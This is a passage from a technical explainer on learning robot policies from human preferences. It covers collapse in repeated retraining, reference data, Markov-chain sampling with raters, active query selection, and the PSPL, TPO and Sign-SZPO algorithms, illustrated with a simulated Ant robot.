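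The drawback of the guarantee is that raters have little influence at these settings. With pairs and α = 0.6, slow walks in the example rise only from 10% to 14%.

Smaller reference shares may well be safe too. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the loop converges when α is at or below the threshold, and an experiment by Ferbach and colleagues suggests that it can. They repeated their image test with a classifier's confidence as the reward, but made two thirds of each training set real images. The class proportions stayed roughly even while the average reward rose and then levelled off. The theorem would require more than 95% real data if each of the 2,500 picks per round came from its own pool, because the 50,000 generated images would then form pools of 20.

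### When the best behaviour is too rare

With an infinite pool, any positive α is enough as long as the reference has a positive probability of producing a top-rated behaviour. Otherwise there can be a minimum:

$$\alpha > \left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\frac{e^{r_*}}{e^{r_*}-e^{r(\tau)}}\right]\right)^{-1}$$

John Kingman's model in genetics uses the same mathematics. Selection favours the fittest members of a population, while mutation keeps adding new ones from a fixed distribution. Mutants correspond to reference data and fitness to e^r. *Emergence of condensation in Kingman's model of selection and mutation* (2012) describes how the population settles into a skewed version of the mutant distribution if mutation is strong enough. If mutation is too weak, a positive fraction of the population gathers at the maximum fitness, which is called *condensation*.

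For example, suppose the fitness q of the mutants lies between 0 and 1 with density 2(1 − q), so near-perfect mutants are rare. The average in the formula is then 2, and the threshold is α = 0.5. With α = 0.3, 60% of the population is spread over the whole range and the other 40% gathers near q = 1. So a small reference share can leave the policy partly collapsed, with some varied runs and many nearly identical ones.

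### Stability, and the choice of reference

Reference data also make the end point less fragile. In the earlier example with two gaits whose rewards were 1.00 and 0.99, a change of 0.02 in one reward completely reversed the outcome. With a finite pool and α above the threshold, Zhao and colleagues prove that an error of at most η in the rewards never moves the policy by more than

$$\frac{\eta\,\rho}{4(1-\rho)},\qquad \rho=K(1-\alpha)$$

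in *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any set of behaviours. With pairs and α = 0.6, this bound equals η, so an error of 0.02 shifts the policy by at most two percentage points, no matter how long the loop runs. Just above the threshold, the bound is much looser. At α = 0.51, it is about 12 times η.

For task transfer, however, the source policy is often a poor reference. If 90% of the source Ant's walks go in the wrong direction, then with a reference share of α = 0.5, at least 45% of the walks will always go in the wrong direction. Even with α = 0.1, at least 9% will.

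A better reference would be source recordings of walks that already head the right way. An engineer could select these once, store them with all their variety of gait, and use them as the reference while raters refine the style. This works for goals that a behaviour either meets or fails, provided the source policy sometimes meets them.

### Keeping the source policy as the proposer

Retraining in every round causes collapse because each selection starts from the result of the last one. The alternative is to draw all the candidates from the source policy and retrain only at the end.

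The rater starts with one walk, x. The source policy generates another, y, and the rater chooses between them. The winner becomes the current walk, and the rater compares it with the next one the policy generates. After every choice, the algorithm records the current walk, even if it was already recorded after the previous choice. The record is a *Markov chain*, a sequence in which the next state depends only on the present one. Psychologists use the same procedure, *Markov chain Monte Carlo with people*, to find out what people have in mind when they hear a word such as "lavender".

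If the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, the chain moves from x to y with probability

$$P(x\to y)=p_0(y)\,\frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(x)}+e^{r(y)}}$$

where p₀ is the source distribution. To see where the chain settles, suppose the current walk already follows the distribution π(x) = p₀(x)e^{r(x)}/Z. The probability of being at x and moving to y is then

$$\pi(x)\,P(x\to y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{p_0(x)\,p_0(y)\,e^{r(x)}e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(x)}+e^{r(y)}}$$

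Swapping x and y leaves the right-hand side unchanged. The chain therefore moves from x to y exactly as often as from y to x, a condition called *detailed balance*, so the distribution π does not change.

For the rater who prefers slow walks, π is 37.5% fast, 37.5% medium and 25% slow. In the long run, about 75 of every 1,000 choices replace a fast walk with a medium one, and about 75 do the reverse. There are also about 30 replacements each way between fast and slow, and about 25 each way between medium and slow.

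One round of selection from an infinite pool would produce these same shares, but the rater compares only two walks at a time. More choices make the record more accurate without pushing the policy any further. If the rater's reward is minus the original hidden cost, the product p₀e^r is the target policy's distribution. A fixed rule that overshoots the target under repeated retraining therefore stops at the target here. Retraining on the record and using the new policy as the proposer brings the overshoot back, because the second chain settles on p₀e^{2r}.

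### The Barker rule

The rater's choice matches an acceptance rule that Barker proposed in 1965 for calculations about plasmas. If the proposals are symmetric, meaning that a move from x to y is proposed as often as the reverse, the rule accepts y with probability

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(x)+\pi(y)}$$

A source policy's proposals are not symmetric, because it proposes common walks more often than rare ones. According to *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021), Hastings extended the rule to this case. His version weights π(y) by the chance of proposing x from y, and π(x) by the chance of proposing y from x. With π = p₀e^r, both terms contain p₀(x)p₀(y), which cancels and leaves the Bradley–Terry probability. So the rater doesn't need to know how common any walk is, a requirement that was the main difficulty with the hidden-cost model.

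*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) uses the same identity, but an AI model compares the images instead of a person. Each comparison is one step of the Barker rule, so the method needs no other queries.

Other rules make better use of each proposal. The Metropolis rule always accepts an improvement, whereas a Bradley–Terry rater sometimes rejects one. Peskun proved in 1973 that the Metropolis rule is optimal, but *Exact MCMC for Intractable Proposals* (2024) cites a result that it is at most twice as efficient as Barker's. When proposals make small random changes to the current state and each rule uses its best step size, the Metropolis rule is 1.39 times as efficient.

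### What the chain requires of its raters

As in rejection sampling, the source policy must be able to produce every behaviour in the target. The raters must also apply the same reward throughout and make mistakes at the rate the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

The requirement about mistakes is easy to overlook. A rater who always picks the better walk never leaves a slow walk for a faster one, so the chain collapses onto slow walks. Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, describe the rater's consistency by a number γ that multiplies the reward. The chain then settles on

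$$\pi(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{\gamma r(x)}$$

At γ = 0.5, the Ant's final shares are 49% fast, 35% medium and 16% slow. As γ grows, the share of slow walks approaches 100%. The final mixture therefore depends on both what the raters like and how noisy they are, and an engineer who wants a particular mixture would have to measure both.

The guarantee also fails if the rater's preferences change over time, as they do in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. A fixed source policy at least keeps generating the whole range of gaits, but the rater may still get used to the current walk, which can win many times in a row.

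### How many choices a chain takes

The first walks in the record depend on where the chain started, so statisticians discard them as *burn-in*. The number of choices needed for burn-in depends on M, the largest ratio of target to source probability, which also determined how many proposals rejection sampling needed. The chance of moving to any walk is at least 1/(2M) times that walk's target probability, so each choice multiplies the distance to the limit by at most 1 − 1/(2M). In the three-gait example, M is 2.5 and this factor is 0.8. With M = 100, the factor is 0.995, and halving the distance can take about 140 choices.

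Later walks are not independent either, because the same walk may appear many times in a row. Bravo-Hermsdorff (2023) discusses both problems in *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks*, a study with over 1,200 online participants. They saw networks of friends or places with some links hidden and filled in the gaps, and each answer became the network for the next person. In theory, such a chain settles on the participants' expectations about networks if they all share the same ones. Using only the last answers would have discarded most of the data, so she fitted a model to every pair of question and answer instead. Raters' choices between walks can all be used too, since each is an ordinary Bradley–Terry comparison from which an algorithm can estimate the reward.

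Harrison and colleagues found that binary choices also gave worse results than richer answers given with a slider. They asked 422 people to find the colours that match eight words, such as "lavender" and "sunset", either by choosing between two colours or by moving a slider that changed one property of a colour. They ran five chains of 30 steps for each word with each method. Another 322 people judged how well the resulting colours fitted the words, and the slider colours scored higher and improved faster. Averaging ten people's slider answers at each step improved the colours further.

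The advantage remained when the researchers accounted for the extra time slider answers take and when they changed the size of the proposed steps. But sliders need a few meaningful dimensions, like those of a colour, and a sequence of joint torques doesn't have them. An engineer could offer sliders for speed or step height only if the policy accepted such settings.

The chain's proposals never depend on the raters' answers, so a physical robot can record them all in advance, which is a practical advantage over repeated retraining. But useful proposals never become more common. If 1% of source walks are slow, 99% of the proposals are still fast or medium after a thousand choices, whereas retraining would have made slow walks common long before then.

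### Noise that differs between behaviours

Zhao and colleagues include rater noise in the retraining loop by adding a random term ε to each candidate's reward. With an infinite pool, selection then acts on

$$Q(\tau)=e^{r(\tau)}\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\varepsilon(\tau)}\right]$$

If the noise is equally strong for all behaviours, the second factor is the same for each and cancels, so the noise doesn't change where the loop ends, even without reference data.

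If opinions vary more about some gaits than others, the loop favours the controversial ones. Suppose everyone gives a plain walk a reward of 1, while rewards for a bouncing walk average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 1. If the noise is normally distributed, the second factor for the bouncing walk is e^{0.5}, so its Q is e^{0.6 + 0.5} = e^{1.1}, compared with e^{1} for the plain walk. Repeated selection eventually removes the plain walk, although people like it more on average. The exponential gives more weight to an enthusiastic rater than to an equally strong critic, which is also why it favoured the gamble earlier.

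The noise in this model is independent for each candidate in a pool, as if a different person judged each walk. A real rater who loves bouncing would prefer every bouncing walk in the pool. To represent lasting differences in taste, the model has to base each choice on one rater with one reward.

### Raters who want different things

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, model choices in this way. A fraction φ of the choices follow a different reward, r̃, which may belong to people with another taste or to people who are deliberately sabotaging the selection. For an infinite pool and no reference data, their update implies that the majority's average reward changes as follows:

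$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}]=\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]+(1-\varphi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}+\varphi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{p_t}[e^{r},e^{\tilde r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

The variance term is never negative. If the covariance is positive, meaning that dissenters tend to like what the majority likes, the average reward still rises. If it is negative, the result depends on which term is larger. (Wei and Zhang's printed bounds for finite pools can fail when the covariance is positive. When both groups have the same taste, the lower bound can exceed the highest possible reward.)

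Suppose walks are either slow or fast. For the majority, e^r is 4 for slow walks and 1 for fast ones, and for dissenters these values are reversed. If dissenters make 30% of the choices and the policy starts with equal shares of each walk, the majority's average e^r rises from 2.5 to 2.86 in the first round, despite the negative covariance. The policy settles at 83% slow walks, where the average is 3.5. If it starts at 95% slow, the average falls from 3.85 to 3.5.

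So disagreement can itself prevent collapse. In this example, dissenters keep fast walks in the mixture if they make more than a fifth of the choices. If they make fewer, slow walks take over completely.

Wei and Zhang warn that the expected reward may oscillate when the covariance is negative. In this example, it doesn't oscillate as long as the dissenters' share and taste stay the same, but Wei and Zhang's model allows both to change between rounds. If the dissenters' share swings between 30% and 50%, the mixture that the policy moves towards shifts between 83% and 50% slow walks, and the majority's average reward rises and falls with it.

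The two groups may also act at different stages. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies a model owner who filters the outputs and a public that chooses among them, much as an engineer might reject unsafe walks before users pick their favourites. Depending on how closely the two groups' preferences agree, the loop can collapse onto a consensus, settle on a compromise of outputs that both groups rate highest, or end in what the paper calls asymmetric refinement. The paper also proves that no repeated selection based on the Bradley–Terry model can simultaneously preserve diversity, give both groups equal influence and make the result independent of the starting policy. An engineer therefore has to decide which of these to give up.

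### Why reference data cannot replace good raters

Reference data limit the damage that hostile raters can do, but they also pull the policy towards the reference, whatever the majority wants. Suppose dissenters make 70% of the choices in the two-gait example. Without reference data, slow walks fall to 17%. If half of each training set comes from a reference with equal shares of both gaits, slow walks settle at 41%, still below the reference's 50%.

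Wei and Zhang prove a bound that allows for the same outcome. With real data in every round, the average reward is guaranteed to stay above that of the real data if the covariance is always positive, but not if it becomes negative. In their image experiments with hostile selection, adding real data moved the output towards the real mixture of classes rather than the classes users preferred.

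## Which candidates should people judge, and how many judgements are needed?

In the methods described so far, raters judge whatever the current policy or the source policy produces. Many of those judgements are wasted. If 1% of the source Ant's walks are slow and the rest are fast, only about one random pair in 50 contains a walk of each kind, and judging the other pairs doesn't show which speed the rater prefers. In a simulator, runs are much easier to get than human judgements, so an algorithm can generate hundreds of runs and show the rater only the most useful pairs.

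### What one answer is worth

A useful comparison is one where the algorithm can't predict the answer but the rater finds it easy. The usual measure of this is *information gain*, the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward. Suppose the algorithm is considering several possible rewards w, and the rater would pick the first walk with probability p_w if w were the true one. The gain in bits is then

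$$I = h\left(\mathbb{E}_w[p_w]\right)-\mathbb{E}_w\left[h(p_w)\right],\qquad h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The function h measures the uncertainty of a two-way choice, from 0 when the answer is certain to 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. The formula takes the total uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the part due to the rater's inconsistency, which would remain even if the reward were known.

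Suppose the algorithm thinks it equally likely that the rater likes slow walks or fast ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, three pairs might compare as follows:

| Pair shown | Chance of picking the first if the rater likes slow walks | Chance if the rater likes fast walks | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slow walk and a fast walk | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.47 bits |
| Two walks of nearly equal speed | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.007 bits |
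| A steady walk and a fall | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 bits |

If the rater picks the slow walk from the first pair, the probability that they like slow walks rises from 50% to 88%. The algorithm would need dozens of comparisons between nearly equal walks to learn as much.

*CRED* (2026) describes two simpler criteria. One picks pairs on which several learned reward models disagree, and the other picks pairs whose answer is most uncertain. The second criterion can't distinguish the first two rows of the table, because the predicted split is even in both. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) addresses this by modelling how reliably a person can answer each query, which makes it less likely to choose nearly identical options.

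Choosing pairs well can greatly reduce the number of judgements needed. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) uses preferences to learn the objective of a controller that plans by predicting the effects of its actions. The controller did about as well with 20 actively chosen pairs as with a set of 280.

According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), the number of comparisons needed depends on the margin, which is roughly how far apart the paired options are in reward, and on how well the comparisons connect the options to each other. If raters compare northbound walks only with other northbound walks, and southbound walks only with other southbound walks, their comparisons can't show which direction they prefer.

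Calculating information gain requires a range of plausible rewards, which is easy to represent when the reward has only a few weights but hard when it is a neural network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents a way to sample plausible networks so that information gain can still be used. Selection also depends on having good pairs to choose from, and *CRED* calls generating them a major challenge.

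### Questions for a reward that must transfer

Choosing questions by information gain gives equal weight to every uncertainty about the reward, including those that don't affect the target task. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this wastes questions when a reward learned on one robot must work on another.

Their alternative measures how well two rewards agree, for example by whether they rank the target robot's trajectories in the same order. For each possible query, the algorithm computes how each of the two answers would change its beliefs about the reward. It then chooses the query after which two rewards drawn from the updated beliefs are expected to agree most. Once all plausible rewards rank the target robot's trajectories the same way, more questions are pointless, even if the exact weights remain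 unknown.

In one test, a simulated Sawyer arm had to learn where to place a spoon when feeding a patient, and the reward then had to work for a Jaco arm, a different robot. A program answered the queries and agreed with the true reward about 95% of the time. All three measures of agreement that the researchers tried led to rewards that fitted the Jaco better than those from information gain. The reward could transfer because it depended on the spoon's distance from its goal, which means the same thing for both arms. The transfer supplied a reward for the Jaco but not a policy.

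Ellis and colleagues also discuss an earlier method by Wilde and colleagues (2020). It looks for two plausible rewards where the best behaviour under each scores poorly under the other, and the rater compares those two behaviours. This suits a search for the best behaviour, but the algorithm has to find the best trajectory for any reward it considers, which can take a lot of computation.

When some parts of the reward are already known, an algorithm can choose questions about the rest. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from a person's demonstrations to a robot arm. Someone who shows the arm how to carry a mug may carefully keep the mug away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people. The algorithm sorts the features of the task into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. It keeps its estimates for the well-taught features, discards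 those for the poorly taught ones, and sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero. Choosing pairs by information gain then favours those that differ in the poorly taught features.

In simulation, using these corrected beliefs outperformed standard active learning by up to 30.8% when queries were few. The same method could suit the Ant. The source task already shows the value of balance and low effort, so an engineer could keep the weights on them and discard only the belief about direction.

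Merker and colleagues also tell the person which features to focus on. In their user study, the explanations and the corrected beliefs each improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. However, the algorithm then assumes the person ignores all other features. If a rater is supposed to judge only direction but rejects an Ant because it fell over, the algorithm will wrongly treat the rejection as a preference about direction.

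### Comparing two plausible best policies

Agnihotri and colleagues choose policies to compare instead of picking from a stock of recordings. Their algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), starts with beliefs about both the reward and the dynamics. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a bell curve of plausible weights. For the dynamics, the algorithm considers how likely each next state is after each action. Each episode has five steps:

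1. The algorithm draws two guesses from its beliefs, each consisting of a reward and a set of dynamics.
2. It computes the best policy for each guess.
3. It runs each policy once.
4. The rater picks the run they prefer.
5. The algorithm updates its beliefs about the reward from the answer and its beliefs about the dynamics from both runs.

After the last episode, PSPL outputs the best policy for the most probable reward and dynamics.

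Suppose the rater wants one of eight headings and the algorithm initially considers all of them equally likely. The two policies then take different headings in seven episodes out of eight, so most answers help identify the one the rater wants. Once the algorithm is 90% sure of one heading, both policies take the same heading about 81% of the time, and those comparisons reveal little about direction. They can still help if the walks differ in other ways that matter to the rater.

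PSPL can also learn from an old set of comparisons before the first episode. Each old answer makes some rewards more plausible and others less, as a new answer would. Using old answers is only safe if the old raters judged the same task. If ten old answers came from people who wanted a fast walk and the new rater wants a slow one, about ten equally informative new answers are needed to cancel them. Discarding beliefs about the features that have changed, as Merker and colleagues do, would avoid this.

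### What the PSPL bound guarantees

The guarantee concerns *simple regret*, the difference in average reward between the best policy and the one the algorithm finally outputs. Bad walks along the way don't count. With S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and K new comparisons, Agnihotri and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 3δ₁,

$$\text{simple regret}\le\sqrt{\frac{20\,\delta_2\,S^2AH^3\,\ln(2KSA/\delta_1)}{2K\left(1+\ln\frac{SAH}{\delta_1}\right)-\ln\frac{SAH}{\delta_1}}}$$

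The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes about four times as many comparisons. Old data enter through δ₂, a bound on the chance that they point to a bad policy:

$$\delta_2=2e^{-N(1+\gamma)^2}+e^{-N(1-\gamma)^3/4}$$

Here N is the number of old comparisons, and γ is an upper bound on the chance that the rater picked the worse run of a pair. With 50 old comparisons and γ = 0.2, δ₂ is about 0.0017, which makes the regret bound about 25 times smaller than with δ₂ = 1. With 50 comparisons and γ = 0.5, the bound is only about 2.2 times smaller.

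The bound is very conservative in absolute terms. Suppose a small problem has six states, two actions and 20 steps per episode, and the highest possible total reward is 20. To guarantee a regret of at most 2 with 70% confidence, the formula requires about 3.4 million comparisons if δ₂ = 1, and about 3,700 with the 50 old comparisons from a rater with γ = 0.2. The Ant's states are continuous, so S is infinite and the bound gives no number.

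The formula also omits coverage, the need for the old runs to include the behaviours that the best policy uses. According to the formula, a million old comparisons of walks in the wrong direction would almost eliminate the regret on a task that requires walking in the right one. Agnihotri and colleagues remark that rarely visited states and actions make the result worse, but their expression for δ₂ contains no term for this.

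### How much the rater's competence matters

As noted earlier, PSPL has one parameter for a rater's consistency, β, and another for their knowledge of the true reward, λ. (As printed, the formula for γ has a sign that makes a less knowledgeable rater seem more reliable, contrary to the paper's own explanation and experiments.)

Exact belief updates are difficult in practice, so Agnihotri and colleagues approximate them. They fit the reward and dynamics to the data repeatedly, each time adding noise to the initial beliefs and randomly leaving out, on average, 25% of the new comparisons and 40% of the old ones. Two of these fits serve as the two guesses. β and λ determine how strongly an answer affects the fit, and their values can differ between raters.

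Tests of this version used RiverSwim, where an agent swims along a short chain of states against a current, and MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. Regret fell as the rater became more consistent or more knowledgeable, and as the old dataset grew. PSPL also had lower regret than two earlier methods, but one of them received no old data, which may explain part of the advantage.

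Raters can be imperfect in different ways. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) assumes a limit on how far their answers depart, in total, from an ideal rater's, and gives a learning algorithm with guarantees under that limit. The paper acknowledges that disagreement can also reflect real differences in taste, which a single ideal rater can't represent.

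### Choosing among several source policies

An engineer may have several trained Ant policies, such as a fast one, a careful one and one trained on rough ground. It helps to know which is the best starting point before collecting many judgements. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of this problem for language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its algorithm, Transfer Policy Optimization (TPO), starts with several existing reward models and the policies they lead to, but without information on how well each reward model matches human preferences.

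They measure how well a source policy π covers the target policy π* by the *coverage coefficient*:

$$\text{Cov}=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi(a)}\right]$$

The coverage coefficient is the average of the ratio whose maximum is M, the bound from rejection sampling. It equals 1 when the two policies are the same and grows as the source produces the target's behaviours less often. In the three-gait example, where the source produces slow walks 10% of the time and the target produces them 20% of the time, M is 2 and the coefficient is 1.12. If the source produces slow walks only 1% of the time, M is 20 and the coefficient is 4.65. If the source never produces them, both M and the coefficient are infinite.

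A policy with a high reward can have poor coverage. Suppose a slow walk earns a reward of 1 and a medium walk earns 0.99. A policy that always walks at medium speed earns nearly the highest possible reward, but it never produces the best walk, so its coverage coefficient is infinite. An engineer who chose a source policy by average reward could pick this one and then find no better walk among its runs.

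A penalty for moving away from a reference policy changes this. Huang and colleagues define a policy's value as

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β now sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is proportional to π_ref·e^{r/β}, the same form as in Korbak and colleagues' formula. Substituting this into the definition gives

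$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

So a policy can only have a nearly optimal value if its distribution is close to the best policy's. It might still omit one rare behaviour, so the researchers admit only policies that make no behaviour more than e^{R/β} times as common or as rare as the reference does, where R is the highest possible reward. They then prove that

$$\text{Cov}\le 1+\kappa\left(e^{2R/\beta}\right)\frac{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)}{\beta},\qquad \kappa(x)=\frac{(x-1)^2}{x-1-\ln x}$$

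With R = 1 and a penalty weight β of 1, a policy whose value is 0.1 below the best has a coverage coefficient of at most 1.93, but the bound rises to almost 500 million when β = 0.1. The bound is therefore useful only if the penalty is fairly strong. Ten rounds of selection from an infinite pool correspond to β = 0.1, so it helps little after many rounds. It also doesn't automatically apply to robot policies trained for high reward without a penalty, because they may have stopped producing some behaviours altogether.

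TPO spends part of its time on ordinary online learning and the rest collecting data with the candidate policy that has the highest estimated value. The candidates include the fixed source policies and a policy that TPO keeps improving by learning from all the comparisons so far. TPO uses optimistic estimates for the source policies, so that those with little data can still be chosen.

The theory bounds *cumulative regret*, the gap in value between the best policy and the policies used, summed over all steps. With W sources, the best of which falls short of the optimum by Δ, regret after T steps grows roughly as W√T until T reaches W²/Δ². Eventually it grows as √T, regardless of the number of sources. With four sources and Δ = 0.1, the change comes at about 1,600 comparisons, ignoring constants, which can be very large because they grow exponentially with the range of rewards.

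### Selecting by win rate

Estimating values takes a lot of computation, so the practical version of TPO uses win rates. A policy's *win rate* against another is the probability that a rater prefers its output, which the algorithm can estimate directly from comparisons. It compares each candidate with the policy currently in training, then collects data with the candidate whose estimated win rate plus a bonus is highest. The bonus shrinks as the candidate takes part in more comparisons, so that a few unlucky ones don't rule it out.

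The current policy is also a candidate, with a win rate of 50% against itself. Once no source beats the current policy more than half the time, the algorithm stops borrowing from the sources.

Win rate is more useful for ruling out bad sources than for identifying good ones. Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the coverage coefficient that increases as the win rate falls. If a source wins only 1% of comparisons against the optimal policy, its coefficient is at least 2.7. At a win rate of 50%, the bound is uninformative because the coefficient is always at least 1. For the Ant, an engineer should therefore also check that the winning source produces a variety of walks.

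In the experiments, a small language model summarised news articles, and a larger reward model judged the summaries in place of human raters. The four sources were two automatic measures of text similarity and two larger language models. After three rounds, TPO's summaries won 54.0% of comparisons with those from training without transfer, 53.3% with those from training that used only the worst source, and 50.6% with those from training that used only the best source. TPO thus did about as well as if it had known the best source from the start, but the gains were small and the experiments did not include robots.

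The theory treats a whole summary as one action. It could also treat a whole walk as one action in a deterministic simulator, but its results don't directly apply to a random environment.

### Improving a policy without a choice model

Most of these methods rely on the Bradley–Terry model. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) doesn't require a known *link function*, the function that turns a difference in reward into a probability of being chosen. It assumes only that the probability of choosing an option rises smoothly with its advantage in reward, that options with equal reward each win half the time, and that swapping the options swaps their probabilities. In an earlier version of the paper, the algorithm was named ZSPO.

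The method changes the policy slightly and asks whether the change helped. If θ is the list of all the policy's parameters, each round has four steps:

1. The algorithm draws a random direction v and creates a second policy with parameters θ + μv, where μ is a small number.
2. Both policies produce N batches of D runs each.
3. For each pair of batches, one from each policy, the rater says which is better.
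4. If the changed policy wins the majority, the algorithm moves θ a small distance along v, and otherwise it moves θ the opposite way.

For small μ, the difference in value between the policies is approximately

$$V(\theta+\mu v)-V(\theta)\approx\mu\,\langle\nabla V(\theta),v\rangle$$

Value rises fastest in the direction of the gradient ∇V. If the changed policy is better, v points at least partly in that direction, and if it is worse, −v does. The majority vote therefore only has to identify which policy is better. If the rater recognises the better batch 60% of the time, a majority of 25 votes is correct about 85% of the time.

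When the policy has many parameters, most of each step is still in directions other than the gradient. With 10,000 parameters, a random direction has a length of about 100, but even with perfect votes, progress along the gradient is only about 0.8 on average. This progress adds up over many rounds, while movements in other directions tend to cancel out.

### Why the rater sees batches of runs

A majority vote on single runs can favour the worse policy. Suppose one policy always earns 1, while another earns 4 in 40% of its runs and nothing otherwise. The second policy averages more, at 1.6, but a rater who almost always picks the better run will prefer the first about 60% of the time. Collecting more votes on single runs doesn't correct this, but if the rater compares the average results of two runs from each policy, the second policy wins about 64% of the time.

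Larger batches reflect a policy's average more accurately. Zhang and Ying prove that the smallest difference in value a rater can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√D, apart from logarithmic factors. But they note that people may struggle to judge the average quality of many runs at once.

The size of the change, μ, involves another compromise. A small change makes the gradient approximation more accurate, but it also produces nearly identical walks, which are the hardest to compare. With the best choice of μ, the average size of the gradient after T rounds is at most of the order of

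$$\sqrt{d}\left(\sqrt{\frac{H}{T}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma'(0)}\,N^{1/4}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_D}\right)$$

Here d is the number of parameters, σ′(0) is the slope of the link function at zero, and ε_D is the smallest detectable difference. The slope is steeper for a more discerning rater, so the algorithm needs fewer votes. To halve the whole bound, it needs four times as many rounds, 16 times as many votes per round and 16 times as many runs per batch, which in total is 64 times as many judgements and 1,024 times as many runs.

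The result is a *stationary point*, where small changes to the parameters no longer improve the policy to first order. This might be the best policy, or one that only a large change would improve. An Ant that walks steadily in the wrong direction could get stuck if every small turn made it stumble. Starting from a source policy that already walks in roughly the right direction reduces this risk.

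On a physical robot, even a small random change to the policy's parameters could cause a fall. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy the robot runs, including the changed versions shown to raters, to satisfy its safety constraints. The method needs a safe starting policy and a limit on how much a change in the parameters can affect safety. A well-tested source policy could serve as the starting policy, but the limit may be difficult to establish for a neural network.

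### Best policy, low regret or a stationary point

The guarantees answer different questions, so their rates of convergence are not directly comparable:

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| PSPL | Finitely many states and actions, a reward based on known features, and Bradley–Terry raters | The final policy approaches the best one |
| TPO | A strong enough penalty for leaving the reference, outputs treated as single actions, and Bradley–Terry raters | The total shortfall during learning grows slowly |
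| Sign-SZPO | A smooth value function and an unknown but well-behaved link function | The policy approaches a stationary point, apart from an error that depends on batch size |

Simple regret is the natural measure when training takes place in a simulator and only the final Ant policy matters. PSPL can show the rater hundreds of terrible walks without adding to its simple regret. Cumulative regret suits a robot that has to work while it learns, because every poor policy counts. Low cumulative regret also leads to a good final policy, since a policy picked at random from those used during learning has an expected shortfall equal to their average. The reverse isn't true, because the learner may have tried many bad policies before finding a good one.

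Choosing queries by information gain alone has no comparable guarantee. Ellis and colleagues prove that their method of choosing queries one at a time can achieve at least 63% of the best possible improvement, but only if earlier answers never make a later query more useful and no query makes the expected result worse. They acknowledge that the criteria in common use don't meet such conditions. For the Ant, with its continuous states and neural network policy, none of these results gives a usable number of judgements, so an engineer has to estimate the number from experiments.

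## Can preferences from earlier tasks replace judgements on the new one?

An engineer who already has judgements from earlier tasks may need fewer new ones, or none at all.

Researchers can pretrain a reward model on the old judgements and then adapt it to the new task, or they can use an algorithm to copy the judgements to runs of the new task as pseudo-labels.

### Pretraining a reward model on other tasks

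Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, pretrained a reward model on ten tasks so that it would adapt quickly to new ones. The tasks came from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm opens doors, pushes blocks and so on. They used MAML, a *meta-learning* algorithm, which trains a model to perform well after a little further training on a new task. For source task *i* with comparisons Dᵢ, one training step changes the model's parameters ψ to

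$$\psi_i' = \psi-\alpha\,\nabla_\psi L(\psi,D_i)$$

where L is the error in predicting the rater's choices under the Bradley–Terry model and α is the step size. MAML looks for the starting parameters ψ that make the total error *after* this step, the sum of L(ψᵢ′, Dᵢ) over all source tasks, as small as possible.

Suppose the reward has one weight for walking north and another for smoothness. Half of the source tasks require walking north and half south, but raters prefer smooth walks in all of them. The weight for walking north should then end up near zero, so a few comparisons on the new task can make it positive or negative. The weight for smoothness starts out positive, so it needs little feedback from the new rater.

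On a new task, the algorithm asks about pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree. After each batch of answers, it returns to the pretrained parameters and adapts them to all the answers so far. This worked better than continuing from the latest parameters. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on the adapted reward. In *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022) apply meta-learning to the policy itself, which then adapts to a new task through preference queries.

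Hejna and Sadigh compared their method with PEBBLE, a preference-learning algorithm that starts each task from scratch. On six new arm tasks with a simulated rater, their method generally did as well as PEBBLE with a twentieth of the comparisons. In another test, a simulated cheetah had to run at 1.5 metres per second after the reward model had trained on ten other speeds. Their method needed about 100 comparisons, while PEBBLE did much worse even with 1,000. Their method needed so few comparisons that they could train some policies on real people's answers.

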